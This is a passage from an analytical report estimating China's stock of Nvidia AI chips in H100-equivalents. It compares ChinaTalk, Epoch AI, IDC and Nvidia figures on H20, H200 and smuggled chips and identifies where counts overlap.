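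### Converting to H100-equivalents

ChinaTalk's figures imply that an A800 counts as 0.315 of an H100, an H800 as 1 and an H20 as 0.150. Its 1.73 million chips come to 378,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with H20s making up 86% of the chips but 59% of the computing power. The ledger's total is slightly lower because it leaves out the H20s that Nvidia sold outside China.

An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so it counts as one H100. The 90,000 H200s therefore have about 40% of the computing power of ChinaTalk's H20 total, though there are nearly 17 times as many H20s.

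The prices suggest that the H100e measure leaves something out. Nvidia earned about $18 billion from the H20s, or $80,000 per H100e, compared with $27,000 per H100e for the H200. Some of the difference arose because Chinese companies had few legal alternatives when they bought H20s. They were also paying for memory, which the measure doesn't count. Epoch AI itself calls the H100e an imperfect proxy that relies on paper specifications.

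The next table converts the same chips by memory capacity, dividing each chip's memory by the 80 GB in an H100.

| Chip | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | H100-equivalents by memory capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A800 | 38,000 | 61,000–121,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 216,000 | 1,734,000 |
| H200 (90,000 sold) | 90,000 | 159,000 |

Measured by memory, the H20s count for eight times as much as they do by arithmetic, and the 90,000 H200s equal only 9% of the H20 total. The arithmetic column is the better guide to how much training the chips could do. For running finished models, the memory column is probably closer to the H20's true value, since the H20 is arguably stronger than an H100 at that work.

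#### ChinaTalk's total for legal purchases

ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 463,000 H100e of chips, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The China-specific chips make up 82% of that total. The rest is about 198,000 A100s (62,000 H100e) that China bought before October 2022 and 22,000 H100e of AMD chips. ChinaTalk left out the H200 because its orders were still unconfirmed.

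Adding the 90,000 H200s to the ledger's 371,000 H100e gives 461,000, almost the same as ChinaTalk's total. The match is a coincidence, because the two sums cover different products. All legal purchases, including H200s, A100s and AMD chips, come to about 545,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk attributes most of the uncertainty in its legal total to the A100. That is hard to accept, since the entire A100 count amounts to only 62,000 H100e, while the ledger's H20 interval is about 120,000 H100e wide.

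### Estimates for 2024

Epoch AI's counts imply 1.06 million H20s for FY2025, which is close to two other estimates. In mid-2024, SemiAnalysis forecast more than a million H20s, worth about $12 billion, and in February 2025, Reuters reported an estimate by analysts of about a million.

These three figures are not fully independent. Reuters did not name its analysts, and their numbers match the SemiAnalysis forecast so closely that they may be the same estimate, repeated after the year had ended. Epoch AI set its H20 price using the Reuters report and an article that relied on SemiAnalysis. It took its revenue figure from Nvidia's accounts, so its estimate is partly independent, but an error in the price could affect all three.

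If the true figure for FY2025 were exactly a million, the ledger's H20 total would fall by 60,000, or 4%, and its computing power by 9,000 H100e. Omdia's customer estimates are a better reason to think the count could be too high, because they leave several hundred thousand H20s without an obvious buyer.

### Huang's 4 million Hopper chips

Jensen Huang's total of 4 million Hopper chips sold outside China by October 2025 comes from Nvidia itself, so it is a stronger check on the method than any analyst's estimate. Epoch AI's count is only 8% higher, but its allocation of Nvidia's compute revenue gives about $126 billion for these chips, compared with Huang's $100 billion. The counts are close because Epoch AI's average price is also higher, at about $30,000 per chip instead of $25,000. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would have bought 5 million chips.

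Epoch AI suggests that rounding, server parts and sales of the lower-grade L40 could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a count can be nearly right because two errors cancel. That could also happen in the H20 estimate for FY2025, for which Nvidia has published neither revenue nor price, but not in the revenue for the quarter to April 2025, which Nvidia disclosed.

Adding the ledger's H800s and H20s to Huang's 4 million gives 5.6 million Hopper chips worldwide. China bought 28% of those chips but less than 8% of their combined computing power, measured in H100e.

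### IDC's 2.2 million Nvidia cards

IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, 2.2 million of them from Nvidia, according to *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters article in Khaleej Times. Nvidia's 2.2 million cards in that one year exceed the 1.93 million Nvidia data-center chips in ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases since 2020.

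Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 27 April 2025 implies about 404,000 H20s. IDC uses calendar years, so the comparison should also include H20s sold from 1 to 26 January, or about 78,000 at the average pace of FY2025. With the few thousand that Nvidia sold under licence later in the year, the total is just under 490,000, which leaves about 1.7 million cards unexplained.

They can't be H20s that the revenue method missed. Nvidia earned about $5.6 billion from H20s in China in calendar 2025. Spread over 2.2 million chips, that would be about $2,500 each, less than the lowest estimate of what an H20 cost to make.

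#### The pattern by half-year

According to a later IDC report, covered in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That implies about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025 and leaves about 0.99 million for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Nvidia cards counted by IDC | H20s and H200s Nvidia sold to China | Difference |
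| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June 2025 | 1.21 million | About 480,000 | 0.73 million |
| July to December 2025 | 0.99 million | About 5,000 | 0.98 million |
| January to June 2026 | 678,000 | Under 36,000 | At least 0.64 million |

H20 sales almost disappeared after April 2025, yet the difference between IDC's count and the revenue-based count stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 million cards per half-year. If the revenue method were missing H20s, the difference should have shrunk when sales fell. The persistent difference suggests that IDC also counts several hundred thousand other Nvidia cards every half-year.

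#### What IDC counts

凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2026, or whether they included the B200 and B300, newer chips that Nvidia can't legally sell to China.

The closest published definition is from IDC's worldwide server tracker, and the China count may use a different one. *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) describes a GPU as typically a removable graphics card. The definition sets no minimum speed, so a server sold with a workstation or gaming card installed would count as accelerated. Cards that users buy separately and install themselves don't make a server count.

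IDC's figures for other companies also suggest that it uses a wider definition. For Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon, IDC's 2025 count is lower than ChinaTalk's total for all years, as a single year's count should be. For AMD, IDC counts about 160,000 cards in 2025 alone, roughly five times ChinaTalk's total for the AMD chip that competes with the H20. The large gaps are therefore at the two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, which both sell graphics cards as well as AI chips.

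#### What could fill the gap

**Workstation and gaming cards** meet the definition, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. Nvidia's revenue from all customers headquartered in China was $6.0 billion in the half-year to January 2026, so 0.98 million cards could have averaged at most about $6,100 each. If China took 36% of Nvidia's sales outside Data Center, as in the earlier FY2024 comparison, the maximum average price falls to about $4,000. Even at an illustrative $2,000 each, the cards would make up half of China's spending outside Data Center, which is a lot to go into servers when China is such a large market for PC games. The RTX PRO 5500 can't be among them, because commercial deliveries were not due until 2027.

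**Other server cards**, such as the L20 and L2, are a more plausible explanation for 2026 than for 2025. Nvidia reported almost no Data Center chip sales to China in the October 2025 quarter, although server makers could have bought some cards earlier or through other countries. In 2026, several billion dollars of Nvidia's China revenue came from Data Center products that the company did not identify.

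**Channel stock** means chips that Nvidia had already sold to distributors and server makers. A server maker may ship an H20 months after Nvidia records the sale, so some chips sold in late 2024 belong in IDC's count for 2025. But Nvidia sold China only about 1.45 million H20s in total, and Blablová and Rahman report that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, which leaves too few to fill much of the gap. Channel stock is even less likely to explain the 678,000 cards in the first half of 2026, because that period began almost nine months after Nvidia's large H20 sales ended.

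Unofficial imports could account for some of the gap. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that smugglers brought 312,000 H100e into China in 2025. That could be 312,000 H100s or about 125,000 B200s, since each B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s. Even the top of ChinaTalk's range, 565,000 H100e, would account for at most a third of the gap.

The most likely explanation is that IDC used a broad definition and counted some smuggled chips and older stock. IDC could also have overestimated, and only a breakdown by product would show which explanation is right. Without one, averaging IDC's count with the ledger would make little sense, because the two probably measure different things.

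The missing cards could still matter for China's total computing power. If each were as fast as an H20, 1.7 million of them would add about 255,000 H100e, more than all the H20s in the ledger. An estimate of all Nvidia hardware running AI in China would have to include them, even though an estimate limited to China-specific chips can leave them out.

### Joining the ledger to other sources of computing power

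ChinaTalk adds legal purchases to three other sources.

| Source | Central estimate, H100e | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Computing used abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

ChinaTalk's interval for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, runs almost exactly from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends. If the four errors were independent, the interval would be narrower, roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The smuggling interval has the same problem because it is the sum of separate ranges for 2024 and 2025.

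A second ChinaTalk article estimated China's computing power from what the country's AI models need, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. This is a useful check on the total but a poor check on the count of legal purchases, because they make up only about 16% of it. Doubling them would raise the total to 3.3 million, still well within the interval.

Combining the sources also creates several ways to count a chip twice.

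| Chips | Where an estimator might count them twice | Where to count them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed H200s running outside the mainland | Legal sales and computing abroad | Computing abroad |
| Licensed H200s that reached the mainland through intermediaries | Legal sales and smuggled chips | Legal sales |
| Chips that smugglers took from a foreign data center | Computing abroad and smuggled chips | Smuggled chips |
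| H20s that Nvidia sold outside China in mid-2025 | Legal sales and computing abroad | Computing abroad, if a Chinese company rents them |
| H20s that one Chinese company rents to another | The owner's chips and the tenant's | The owner's chips |
| Smuggled cards that IDC may have counted | IDC's total and smuggled chips | Smuggled chips |

The first overlap is probably the largest. Nvidia sold between 30,000 and 102,000 H200s that had not reached the large internet companies' mainland sites. If all of them were running abroad, they would equal 3% to 10% of ChinaTalk's estimate for foreign computing. That estimate covers known projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in South-East Asia, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. The allowance could already include H200s in an unnamed Malaysian data center, so they may be hard to find in the estimate.

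The H200s waiting in Hong Kong don't belong in any of these categories until someone installs them, though any that Nvidia has already sold count as sales. An estimate of China's usable computing power should therefore add to ChinaTalk's legal total only the 30,000 to 50,000 H200s delivered to the mainland. The H200s running abroad belong in the estimate for foreign computing.
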